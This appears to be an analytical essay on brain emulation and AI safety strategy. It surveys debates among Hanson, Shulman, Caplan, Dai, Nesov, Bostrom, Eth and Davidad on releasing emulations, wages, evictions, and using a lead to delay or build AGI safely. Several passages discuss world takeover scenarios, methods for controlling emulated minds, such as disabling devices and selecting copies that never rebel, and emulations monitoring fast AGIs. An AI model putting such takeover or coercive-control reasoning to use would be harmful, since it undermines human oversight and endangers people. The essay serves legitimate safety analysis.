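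Hanson also argued in 1994 that delay is bad for everyone else. Computers keep improving, so emulations that arrive later will be cheaper and faster from the start. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then take almost every job before anyone else could compete. Eckersley and Sandberg likewise thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

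Both arguments are about delays of years. A leading group might keep emulation to itself for a few months, and ordinary hardware improves little in that time. But if the group's emulations made themselves ten times cheaper in those months, the release would be much more sudden.

### The case for waiting

Shulman thought that even a group interested only in profit should improve its emulations before selling them. Suppose an emulation costs $150 an hour to run and its work sells for $200 an hour, so the group makes $50 an hour. If the group can cut the cost to $15, it makes $185 an hour, and it can also undercut people in much lower-paid jobs. If it sells too early and loses control of the software, competitors will take most of these profits.

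This argument is stronger against licensing emulations than against selling their work, because a group that sells only the work can keep its monopoly, earn money for hardware and continue improving the software.

Shulman's stronger reason to hesitate about wider release was that a group can't undo it. A group that waits a month can still release the technology later. Release would also give other states and groups the chance to try the takeover that the first group had declined to attempt.

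Shulman also doubted that profit would motivate a chief executive who understood the consequences of releasing emulations. Money is useful only while there is an economy to spend it in and somebody to enforce the owner's claim to it. If the release would soon destroy both, and might get the executive killed, trillions of dollars would be a poor reward.

Hanson wrote that anyone who could save some capital would benefit enormously from letting the population of emulations grow freely. Shulman suggested that selfish people who could make a deal among themselves would choose to avoid unrestricted growth. Hanson replied that if possible future people could join the negotiations, they would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all. But as Shulman pointed out, they can't join, so the deal depends on what living people expect to gain.

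That depends on whether their property would survive. Even an executive who expects to lose it has little reason to hold back if a rival will release emulations next month anyway. Shulman's argument therefore applies mainly to a group with a long lead.

### What leading AI companies have done

By 2026 the leading AI companies had mostly sold access to their models and kept the software. Customers use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over the internet, while the models stay on computers the companies control. The companies also use new models internally before selling them, and sometimes release them to a small set of customers first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

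Developers that are further behind, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, have been more willing to let people download their models. They have less of a monopoly to lose, and free models can win them users.

Hanson was right that the revenue would be hard to refuse, at least for companies in this position. Yudkowsky was also right that such companies could sell services without selling the software. They have not had to choose between selling services and improving their models, because their customers and their own researchers use the same models.

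None of this shows what a company would do with a year's monopoly, because the leading AI companies have had rivals perhaps a month behind. A company that waited until its product was ten times better would have lost its customers to a competitor.

AI companies can withdraw a service much more easily than a download. Anthropic took its two restricted models offline in June 2026 and later brought them back, but Z.ai could not have done this with a model already on thousands of other people's computers.

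### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's 1994 essay uses the example of a contract lawyer to explain what happens after a wide release. She agrees to let someone copy her if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Most lawyers might refuse, but a few who accept are enough, because investors can keep lending money to make more copies of them.

Suppose 1,000 human lawyers each earn $200 an hour. Hardware for an emulated lawyer rents for $8 an hour, and repaying the loan that paid for the copy adds another $2. Suppose also that customers buy twice as many hours of legal work whenever the price halves.

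| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage | What a copy has left after hardware and loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200 | $190 |
| 2,000 | $100 | $90 |
| 10,000 | $20 | $10 |
| 20,000 | $10 | Nothing |

Copying stops once the wage falls to $10 an hour, because another copy could not cover its costs. Human lawyers who keep working also earn $10 an hour, or about $20,000 a year. Customers spend as much on legal work as before, but the hardware owner gets $8 of every $10 a copy earns, and the lender gets the other $2.

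If hardware is scarce, wages fall less. If there were only enough hardware for 4,000 copies, there would be 5,000 lawyers, including the humans, and the wage would settle at $40. The copies would be no richer, because hardware owners could raise the rent to $38. At 2026 prices, hardware for one emulation costs thousands of dollars an hour, so a release would not lower anyone's wages.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist who studies automation, is more optimistic about a similar world. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that once AGI can do all economically valuable work, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. But Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would be higher than before AGI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources.

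Hanson and Restrepo agree that the cost of computing sets the wage, but differ over how high that cost would be. Hanson expects factories to keep making computers until they are cheap, while in Restrepo's model more computing power is always useful, so it stays valuable. Human workers and emulations would also both need land and energy. If those became expensive enough, even a higher wage might not cover a person's food and rent.

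### Who gains, and how fast

In Hanson's scenario, people who own capital, such as shares in firms that make hardware or lend to emulations, could stop working and still get richer. In 1994 he advised people to buy a mixture of assets so they wouldn't depend on a wage. He thought a ban would only delay emulation until some other country developed it, and preferred to compensate the losers with a tax on emulations and copying. He admitted in a footnote that if each copy counted as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

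If factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, the economy might double every month or week instead of every 15 years, according to *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012).

*The Age of Em* settles on one month, partly because of an estimate about 3D printers. Some can print about half their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long.

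An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. An investment of $10,000 that kept pace would then be worth about $41 million, while a person with no savings would gain nothing this way. Much of the new output would be of little use to people, though. Hanson told a reader that such an economy would mostly make what emulations need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling.

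Bryan Caplan, an economist and friendly critic of Hanson, called the growth forecast the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib. He argued that zoning rules could slow construction, as could shortages of resources or good locations. If emulations were bad at some essential task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, which would make the economy double about every seven or eight years.

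Hanson replied that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation would have a strong reason to remove obstacles if that let it dominate the world. In the 2016 follow-up for Econlib, Caplan answered that monthly doubling would require overcoming bottlenecks faster and faster, and he put the odds of such growth at one in a million even if emulation worked.

One in a million seems far too confident, since Hanson is right that growth has sped up enormously before. But doubling every month looks optimistic for the hardware that emulations would run on. The world's stock of AI chips is projected to be doubling about every nine months in 2027, even with some of the richest companies trying to buy as many as they can. Emulated engineers could shorten that time, but they would first have to build new chip factories.

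### Evictions, wave after wave

In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", his second post in the 2008 debate, Shulman argued that besides facing low wages, most emulations would expect to lose their hardware before long, because workers who were even slightly better would replace them completely.

Suppose a new version of the $10 lawyer does 5% more work per hour. It earns $10.50 and can offer $8.50 for hardware that used to rent for $8. The old copies can't pay the new rent, so their owners evict them. The new copies have nothing left over either, because the extra 50 cents goes to whoever owns the hardware.

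At first the better workers might come from scanning more people, but later they would mostly come from training. Suppose it takes 5,000 hours to learn a new body of law. Training one emulation would cost $40,000 in hardware, while training a million existing copies separately would cost $40 billion, so an investor would train one and copy it. If the training let each of a million new copies earn 50 cents an hour more, they would earn back its cost in about five minutes.

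Shulman thought such evictions could provoke a revolt, unless owners had methods of control that would also be strong enough for a world takeover.

Hanson answered the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". Ordinary people in poor societies have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, he wrote, and most of those societies weren't totalitarian. Each new way of life has looked immoral to people used to the old one, yet the few groups that adopted it did so well that others followed or lost out. He also listed ways to prevent a revolt:

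- Fit bodies with devices that can locate and disable them.
- Introduce better versions gradually, and keep copies that will become obsolete together on separate hardware.
- Train copies of the same person for several jobs, so that one new skill does not displace them all.
- Choose emulations that have never rebelled, even in a simulated revolt.
- Let other copies of the same person own the hardware and carry out the eviction.

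Shulman agreed that such methods could work, and said his point was that Hanson's scenario needed powerful means of control. Hanson thought that repossessing bodies, as lenders repossess cars, and checking work histories fell far short of what a world dictatorship would need.

Hanson has the better case on most of the list. Keeping obsolete copies apart, for example, makes a revolt harder to organise but doesn't produce soldiers willing to conquer anyone. The simulated revolts are an exception, because an owner who can run any number of realistic tests on emulations and copy only those that obey could select for much more than a willingness to leave when the rent is due.

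Owners might also avoid revolts by promising emulations retirement in a slow virtual world. If retirees ran at a thousandth of normal speed, a thousand of them could take turns on hardware that costs $8 an hour, so each would cost less than a cent an hour, or about $70 a year. Each retiree would experience only about nine hours per calendar year. If the era of emulations lasts a year or two, as Hanson expects, a retiree would experience less than a day of retirement before it ended. Almost all of the promised retirement would come afterwards, and someone would have to honour the promise then.

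### Docile workers and altered minds

Caplan suggested an easier way to keep the peace. He argued that employers who can choose anyone to copy will choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and that such emulations would pose no serious threat to humanity. This helps Hanson explain why nobody resists eviction, but it also supports Shulman's argument, since a government could give docile workers much worse orders.

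Caplan thought that if emulations are as human as Hanson says, their owners would use threats and pain, because the emulations could not quit. Hanson replied that pain motivates people only in routine physical work, and that nobody gets the best from the world's most productive people by torturing them. Stalin's nuclear scientists are a counterexample, though only one, because they worked under threat of execution and produced a bomb quickly.

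Caplan also thought ordinary people would soon lose their property. Hanson hoped emulations would leave humans alone for the same reasons that workers today don't rob pensioners, such as personal ties and a shared legal system. But emulations would live through millennia in a calendar year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%.

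That requires a hundred generations a year. At a speed-up of 1,000 and 25 years per generation, there would be 40 generations a year, and the chance would be about 18%. Either probability is alarming for a risk that recurs every year. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worried more about what competition would do to the emulations. Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) accepts most of *The Age of Em* but expects employers to alter minds much more than the book predicts. They could remove sexual desire, apply the effects of stimulants only to the parts of the brain a task needs, and take control of workers' sense of reward. Workers would end up unable to want anything but the next task. Alexander compared this to an economy in which companies run by algorithms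 trade only with each other, and nobody is left to enjoy what they make.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this underrates how much human traits contribute to productivity. Workers who take breaks get more done, people notice problems when their minds wander, and friendships help people at work. He also did not see why people absorbed in their work should matter less, since many of those we admire most are workaholics.

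This is a good reason to doubt that crude changes would be profitable, but it is less reassuring about small ones. A reader pointed out that if an altered emulation did the same job with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an entire industry. An employer could choose between versions by testing which earns more, without a theory of which human traits matter. Traits that help would survive, and the rest could disappear even if people valued them.

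### Whether release brings AGI sooner

A wide release would let many more groups put fast emulated researchers to work on AGI. If the first group sells only its emulations' work, it can refuse such projects, although a customer might hide one by dividing it into innocent-looking jobs. Once customers have their own emulations, the group can't reliably prevent such projects.

Selling or releasing the technology would not necessarily bring AGI sooner than if the first group rushed to build it alone. That group could put all its chips into AGI research, while in an open market the same chips might run emulations of contract lawyers. Competing laboratories would also repeat one another's work. Release would make the most difference if the first group would otherwise have held back, because without release everyone else would have to hold back too.

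Suppose each group with emulations independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement not to build AGI for a year. The chance that nobody breaks it is 95% with one group, 60% with ten, and 8% with fifty. Inspections could improve these odds, but more groups would mean more places to inspect.

On the other hand, release makes it harder for one group to take over the world. Several groups with similar emulations could resist each other, and a mistake or cruel decision by one of them would not bind everyone. However, Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and destabilising if computing time is easy to steal. If it were easy to steal, whoever was best at hacking could take over the machines running everyone else's emulations.

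The hardware needed to run emulations also affects how widely releasing the technology would spread power. As long as only a few governments and very large companies can run emulations, they may be numerous enough to stop any one from dominating the rest but still few enough to negotiate with each other. That would change once an emulation could run on a single chip.

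## Using the lead to hold AGI back or build it carefully

A group with a lead could also keep emulation to itself and have its emulated researchers spend their subjective time working out how to make AGI safe. In this debate, an unsafe AGI is one that pursues aims its builders did not intend and that people can no longer stop. The group would build AGI only when it was satisfied with the researchers' answer. If it was never satisfied, it could refuse to build AGI at all.

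### Three ways emulations could help

In the 2011 abstract, Salamon gave three ways emulations could make the later arrival of AGI safer. One is to choose the right people to scan. Psychologists know a great deal about people but nothing about the minds of future AGIs, so a group could select candidates well in advance. It could also design institutions that make it in each member's interest to do what the group needs, for example by rewarding one team of emulations for every flaw it finds in another team's AGI design.

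Using the lead for either purpose requires time to prepare before the first scan. It also requires that human psychology still apply to people who live as software, and no psychologist has data on how 400 years of work affects a person.

Emulations could also monitor AGIs that think and act too fast for people to follow. A person reads about four words a second. If an AI writes 100 words a second, 25 people reading in parallel could keep up, as could five emulations at a speed-up of 5. A single emulation at a speed-up of 1,000 could follow 40 such AIs.

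Monitoring therefore needs emulations that are fast and preferably cheap. The five slower emulations would cost $200,000 an hour at the 2026 memo's central price, while the 25 people would cost $5,000 an hour at its wage for a senior worker. The monitors also have to understand what they read, which gets harder as later AGIs become less humanlike.

Salamon's remaining point is that fast emulations could rely on theory instead of brute force. This matters for safety because someone who understands why an AGI works has a better chance of predicting what it will do. But emulations have this advantage only if each one needs far less hardware than the memo's figure of 20,000 chips.

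### Whether extra time favours the careful

Careless groups could use emulations too. In the 2012 comments on MIRI's report from its 2011 workshop, Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, two regular writers on LessWrong, disagreed about whether careless or careful groups would benefit more.

Nesov saw safety research as a race against everyone who might build an unsafe AGI first. Safe AGI is harder to build, so in any given year an unsafe one is more likely to arrive. Emulation speeds up both kinds of research and doesn't change the odds unless the careful researchers get far more emulations than everyone else. With that advantage, they could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem, compared with at most 150 years, and more likely 50 to 80, before emulation arrived. But Nesov saw no reason to think they were more likely to gain that advantage than to solve the problem without emulation.

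Dai thought the race for emulation would at least be fairer. A group trying to build safe AGI has a harder task than its rivals, so it needs a large advantage in people and computers. In a race for emulation everyone has the same task, and the careful group might need to win by only a small margin.

Dai also argued that a careless winner might become careful. Whoever dominated emulation would have no strong reason to go straight on to AGI, because AGI would give them little they didn't already have. They would also have plenty of subjective time to think it over. Nesov replied that the only reason to rush would be "natural stupidity", and wanted researchers to develop enough theory beforehand to make deliberate delay respectable.

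Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that each year of research brings a 3% chance that somebody completes an unsafe AGI and a 1% chance that a careful group completes a safe one. If a subjective year of emulated research counts the same as a year of human research, the odds are:

| Who has emulations | Speed-up | Chance that safe AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 25% |
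| Everyone, from the same day | 1,000 | 25% |
| The careful group alone for six months, then everyone | 5 | 26% |
| The careful group alone for six months, then everyone | 1,000 | 99% |

Nesov is right that nothing changes if everyone gets the same speed-up at the same time. A six-month lead at a speed-up of 1,000 gives a careful group 500 subjective years, which is almost always enough in this example, but the same lead hardly matters at a speed-up of 5.

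The 99% is generous, because it assumes that the 500th year of thinking is as likely to bring success as the first and that slow experiments never delay safety research. It also applies only if the careful group gets emulation first. Suppose four equally able projects are competing and only one is careful. If the other three would all rush to AGI after winning, the chance of a safe outcome is about 25%, the same as without emulation. If each of those three had a 50% chance of taking care after winning, it would be about 62%. The chance of a safe outcome therefore depends mostly on whether Dai is right that a winner wouldn't hurry.

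That claim is weak while emulations are expensive, since AGI would supply their owner with workers at a small fraction of the price. An owner might also want AGI for its medical benefits. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom accepted that people who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to want advanced technology soon, because it might save those people from dying. But if emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans, a hundred subjective years of caution would delay any cures by only five weeks.

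Dai and Nesov also disagreed about what to do before emulation arrived. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, which seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI. Nesov wanted the research to continue, because if AGI was easy, it would probably arrive before emulation, and only research done by then would help. In another thread, Nesov put the risk that nobody would ever solve the problem at about 95% with early research and 97% without it.

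### One dangerous transition or two

If emulation comes first, the world has to get through two transitions, first to emulation and then to AGI, whereas if AGI comes first and turns out to be safe, it can manage the later arrival of emulation.

Bostrom expected the second transition, from emulations to AGI, to be gentler than if AGI arrived in today's world. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AGI would have less of an advantage over them. The minds in charge would also be closer to it in ability, which would probably make it easier to control.

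Bostrom was less confident about the arrival of emulation itself. *Superintelligence 27* summarises several doubts. A copy might need more detail to keep a person's values than to do a person's job, and human values are not always nice. Nobody knows how emulations would behave after engineers modified them. If emulation brought slower change than designed AI, that might allow more control, but it would also make competition between several powers more likely.

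Let a be the chance of catastrophe if people build AGI first, e the chance of one when emulation arrives, and b the chance of one when emulations later build AGI. Emulation first is the safer order if

(1 − e)(1 − b) > 1 − a

If e is 10%, the result depends heavily on how dangerous AGI would be in human hands:

| Risk if people build AGI first | Emulation first is safer if emulations get the later risk below |
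|---|---|
| 15% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 86% | 84% |

The 86% corresponds to the 2011 workshop's rough estimate for designed AI. Someone who believes that estimate should accept the extra transition for almost any reduction in the risk, while someone who puts the risk at 15% should accept it only if emulations would cut the risk by nearly two-thirds. Bostrom similarly thought that promoting emulation made more sense for people who were pessimistic about human control of AGI. He thought that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect was unclear once he added the risk of a second.

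Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that emulation first would be better. Like Bostrom, Eth thought that designed AGI would eventually be more powerful than emulations, and that its arrival would be the more dangerous of the two transitions. The case for emulation rests on several premises:

- **Emulation would arrive fairly safely.** A copied brain has compassion built in and tolerates small errors, and psychiatrists could screen it. It would also be hard to improve quickly, because brains are messy.
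- **The first emulations would be unusually ethical.** More people would want to upload someone much better than themselves than someone much worse.
- **Such people would be better at building AGI.** They would think faster, and if a highly competent team of them couldn't build it safely, ordinary people would be even less likely to.
- **They could teach it human values.** Fast emulations could give an AI far more examples and feedback than people can. Engineers could even connect an AGI to an emulated brain, so that the emulated person supplied the wishes and the AGI carried them out.
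- **Work on emulation would not produce brain-like AGI first.** Eth and Bostrom both considered brain-like AGI the most dangerous kind, because it would be hard to align with human values and would lack a copied person's compassion.

Eth supported the first premise by pointing out that none of the seven billion existing human-level minds has taken over the world. But none of them could make a million copies of itself or think 1,000 times faster, and Shulman's takeover scenarios rely on copying. The second premise holds only while people choose candidates for their character. Eth conceded that profit would probably matter much more in a competitive market. Hanson expects such a market to favour patient workers who make few mistakes, which would help with safety, but competing firms might skip precautions.

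The premise about teaching values has weakened since 2017, when specifying ideas such as fairness and happiness for a machine seemed a huge task. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from text. But an AI can learn what people value and still not act on it, so giving it more examples may not help.

The last premise matters most for anyone deciding whether to speed up emulation. Suppose AGI built by people carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and achieving emulation first reduces the total risk to 23.5% (e = 10%, b = 15%). If brain-like AGI carries a 50% risk, trying for emulation increases the overall risk when the chance of getting brain-like AGI instead exceeds about one in four. The 2026 essay on spillover gives reasons to expect that the chance is higher.

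Eth's remedy was to develop tiny probes that can measure activity inside living synapses. Emulation would probably need such probes and brain-like AGI might not, so better probes should help emulation more. This seems right, but AI developers could also learn from the probes' measurements.

### Davidad's plan to run safety researchers faster

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, has described a plan to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster. Most other proposals try to slow AI down or make these researchers more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a LessWrong dialogue about the plan between Davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and a forum user called jacobjacob. Davidad thought the plan might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding, and the participants discussed a budget of about $500 billion over 15 years.

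Much of that money would go on microscopes. Technicians would swell the brain's tissue to 11 times its size in each direction, so that light microscopes could resolve its smallest parts. The brain would grow from 1,400 cubic centimetres to about 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging all of it in ten years would take roughly 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. That is about six million microscope-years of imaging, compared with 16,000 in the 2026 memo, which assumes much faster microscopes.

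Imaging the brain with X-rays from particle accelerators could be far cheaper. Davidad estimates that about 300 beamlines could do it in ten years for $3 billion. X-rays show the shapes of cells well but can distinguish very few of the proteins in them.

Davidad expected the proteins in neurons' membranes to be the main obstacle, and put the chance that they would block the project at about 70%. Probably dozens of kinds affect how a neuron processes signals, and a scan would have to tell them apart, perhaps with combinations of coloured tags. The participants also worried that the project might never get experiments, scans and simulations to work together well enough to show what the model was missing.

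Volunteers might be scarce too, because the scan destroys the brain. One commenter expected any volunteers to be very unusual people and possibly dangerous fanatics, which would be a serious problem for a plan that relies on choosing trustworthy people. Others replied that explorers have accepted terrible odds before, and that people who are about to die anyway might volunteer.

The doubt about memory is more serious. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Davidad wrote that an upload made by any known process probably couldn't learn or form memories. Another commenter wrote that an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't learn would still be much better at string theory than GPT-4, a leading AI model of the time, but couldn't write groundbreaking papers.

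Such an emulation might still be useful if people could divide safety research into pieces small enough to solve without learning anything new. Davidad was very uncertain whether that is possible.

Even researchers who can learn might use the extra time badly. One commenter guessed that a community of ordinary safety researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible solution that didn't work, and end up killing everyone. That commenter had more hope for upgrading the emulations' abilities. Another thought a hundred years would be enough, if the problem can be solved at all.

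Which of them is right depends on whether researchers can recognise a wrong answer before they build an AGI that relies on it. Extra time lets them find and correct mistakes if they can test their ideas on weaker systems. But if the only real test is the AGI itself, a century of work may make them more confident without correcting their mistakes.

By the time of the dialogue, Davidad had stopped pursuing the plan, partly because even emulations that could learn did not seem enough to save the world.

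### The 2026 memo's objections

The 2026 memo's author doubts that emulations would do much for safety even if they worked, and considers three possible uses.

One proposal is to emulate trusted people and run the copies during a critical period. One objection is that AI would be far cheaper and the copies might be no more trustworthy. Small errors could leave an emulation "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in circumstances that no human has ever faced. Engineers can also see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into testing it.

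The objection about trust is debatable. An emulation is also software, so engineers could read its internal state too, and people have long experience of judging other people. But that experience is of judging people who age, depend on others and exist only once.

Another use of the lead is to upgrade an emulation step by step until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. But the author points out that drugs and small genetic differences already change people's personalities, and that making somebody much more intelligent is a far larger change. Everyone else would also have to stop improving designed AI in the meantime, even though it would be easier to improve than an emulation.

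The last use is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. But language models already contain a detailed picture of those values, and researchers can interview living people without a fatal brain scan. A single emulated person's values also might not be representative.

Much of this assumes that AGI already exists when emulations arrive. If emulation comes first, there would be no AGI to do the work more cheaply, but human researchers could. Running 20 emulations at five times human speed costs $7 billion a year, which would employ 17,500 people at the memo's wage. Until emulations become much cheaper or faster, a careful group would usually do better to hire people.

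The author concludes that emulations could matter for safety mainly during a global halt in AI development, and that preparing for this now is probably not worth the money. A stable halt would last long enough for emulations to be ready anyway, while a very unstable one would collapse before they were ready.

The author estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months. If emulations take 12 months to build during a halt, this speedup raises the chance that they arrive before the halt collapses by at most 0.9 percentage points, though the author considers 0.3 points more realistic. The author puts the chance of a world with such a halt and useful emulations at 1%, and assumes that emulations arriving in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures by the 0.3-point increase gives an overall reduction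 in risk of about three in a million. The reduction would be ten times larger if such a world were ten times more likely.

### Whether one leader can hold AGI back

If the leading group declines to build AGI, it delays AGI only until another group is ready to build it. If a rival that wants AGI is six months behind, the delay lasts about six months, and by the end the leader has lost its lead. To hold AGI back for longer, the leader has to stop others from building it or get them to agree not to.

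Stopping others from building AGI would take many of the same powers as a takeover. The leader would have to find forbidden projects in other countries and shut them down, using emulations who stayed loyal throughout. Even if the leader wanted only to prevent a disaster, other governments would have trouble telling it apart from a group that wanted to rule them, and might attack it or speed up their own projects.

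The leader would need much less control if its emulations were very fast. Suppose safety research needs 100 subjective years, and any arrangement for restraining rivals has a 10% chance of failing each year:

| Speed-up | Calendar time needed | Chance that the restraint lasts long enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 years | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 99% |

A group with a six-month lead might not need to restrain anyone at the higher speed, but at a speed-up of 5 it would have to hold back the rest of the world for two decades.

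The leader would still have to deal with its rivals after finishing the research. A commenter on Davidad's plan pointed out that not building strong AGI is already a completely effective safety strategy, but that not everyone will follow it. People might ignore the emulations' advice too. If the researchers found a safe design that was as cheap and capable as the dangerous ones, the leader could publish it, and most rivals would have little reason to refuse it. If the safe design were slower or more expensive, some rivals would prefer a dangerous one, and the leader would again need an agreement or a way to stop them.

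AI companies have already made joint promises of restraint. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. But the commitments were voluntary, and the companies could choose their own thresholds.

A leader with emulations could offer other countries a share of the technology, or of what its emulations produce, if they accepted inspections and agreed not to develop AGI. The offer would be worth less as rivals got closer to having their own emulations, so the leader would need to start negotiating early. But sharing the technology would give more groups the means to build AGI quickly if the agreement broke down.
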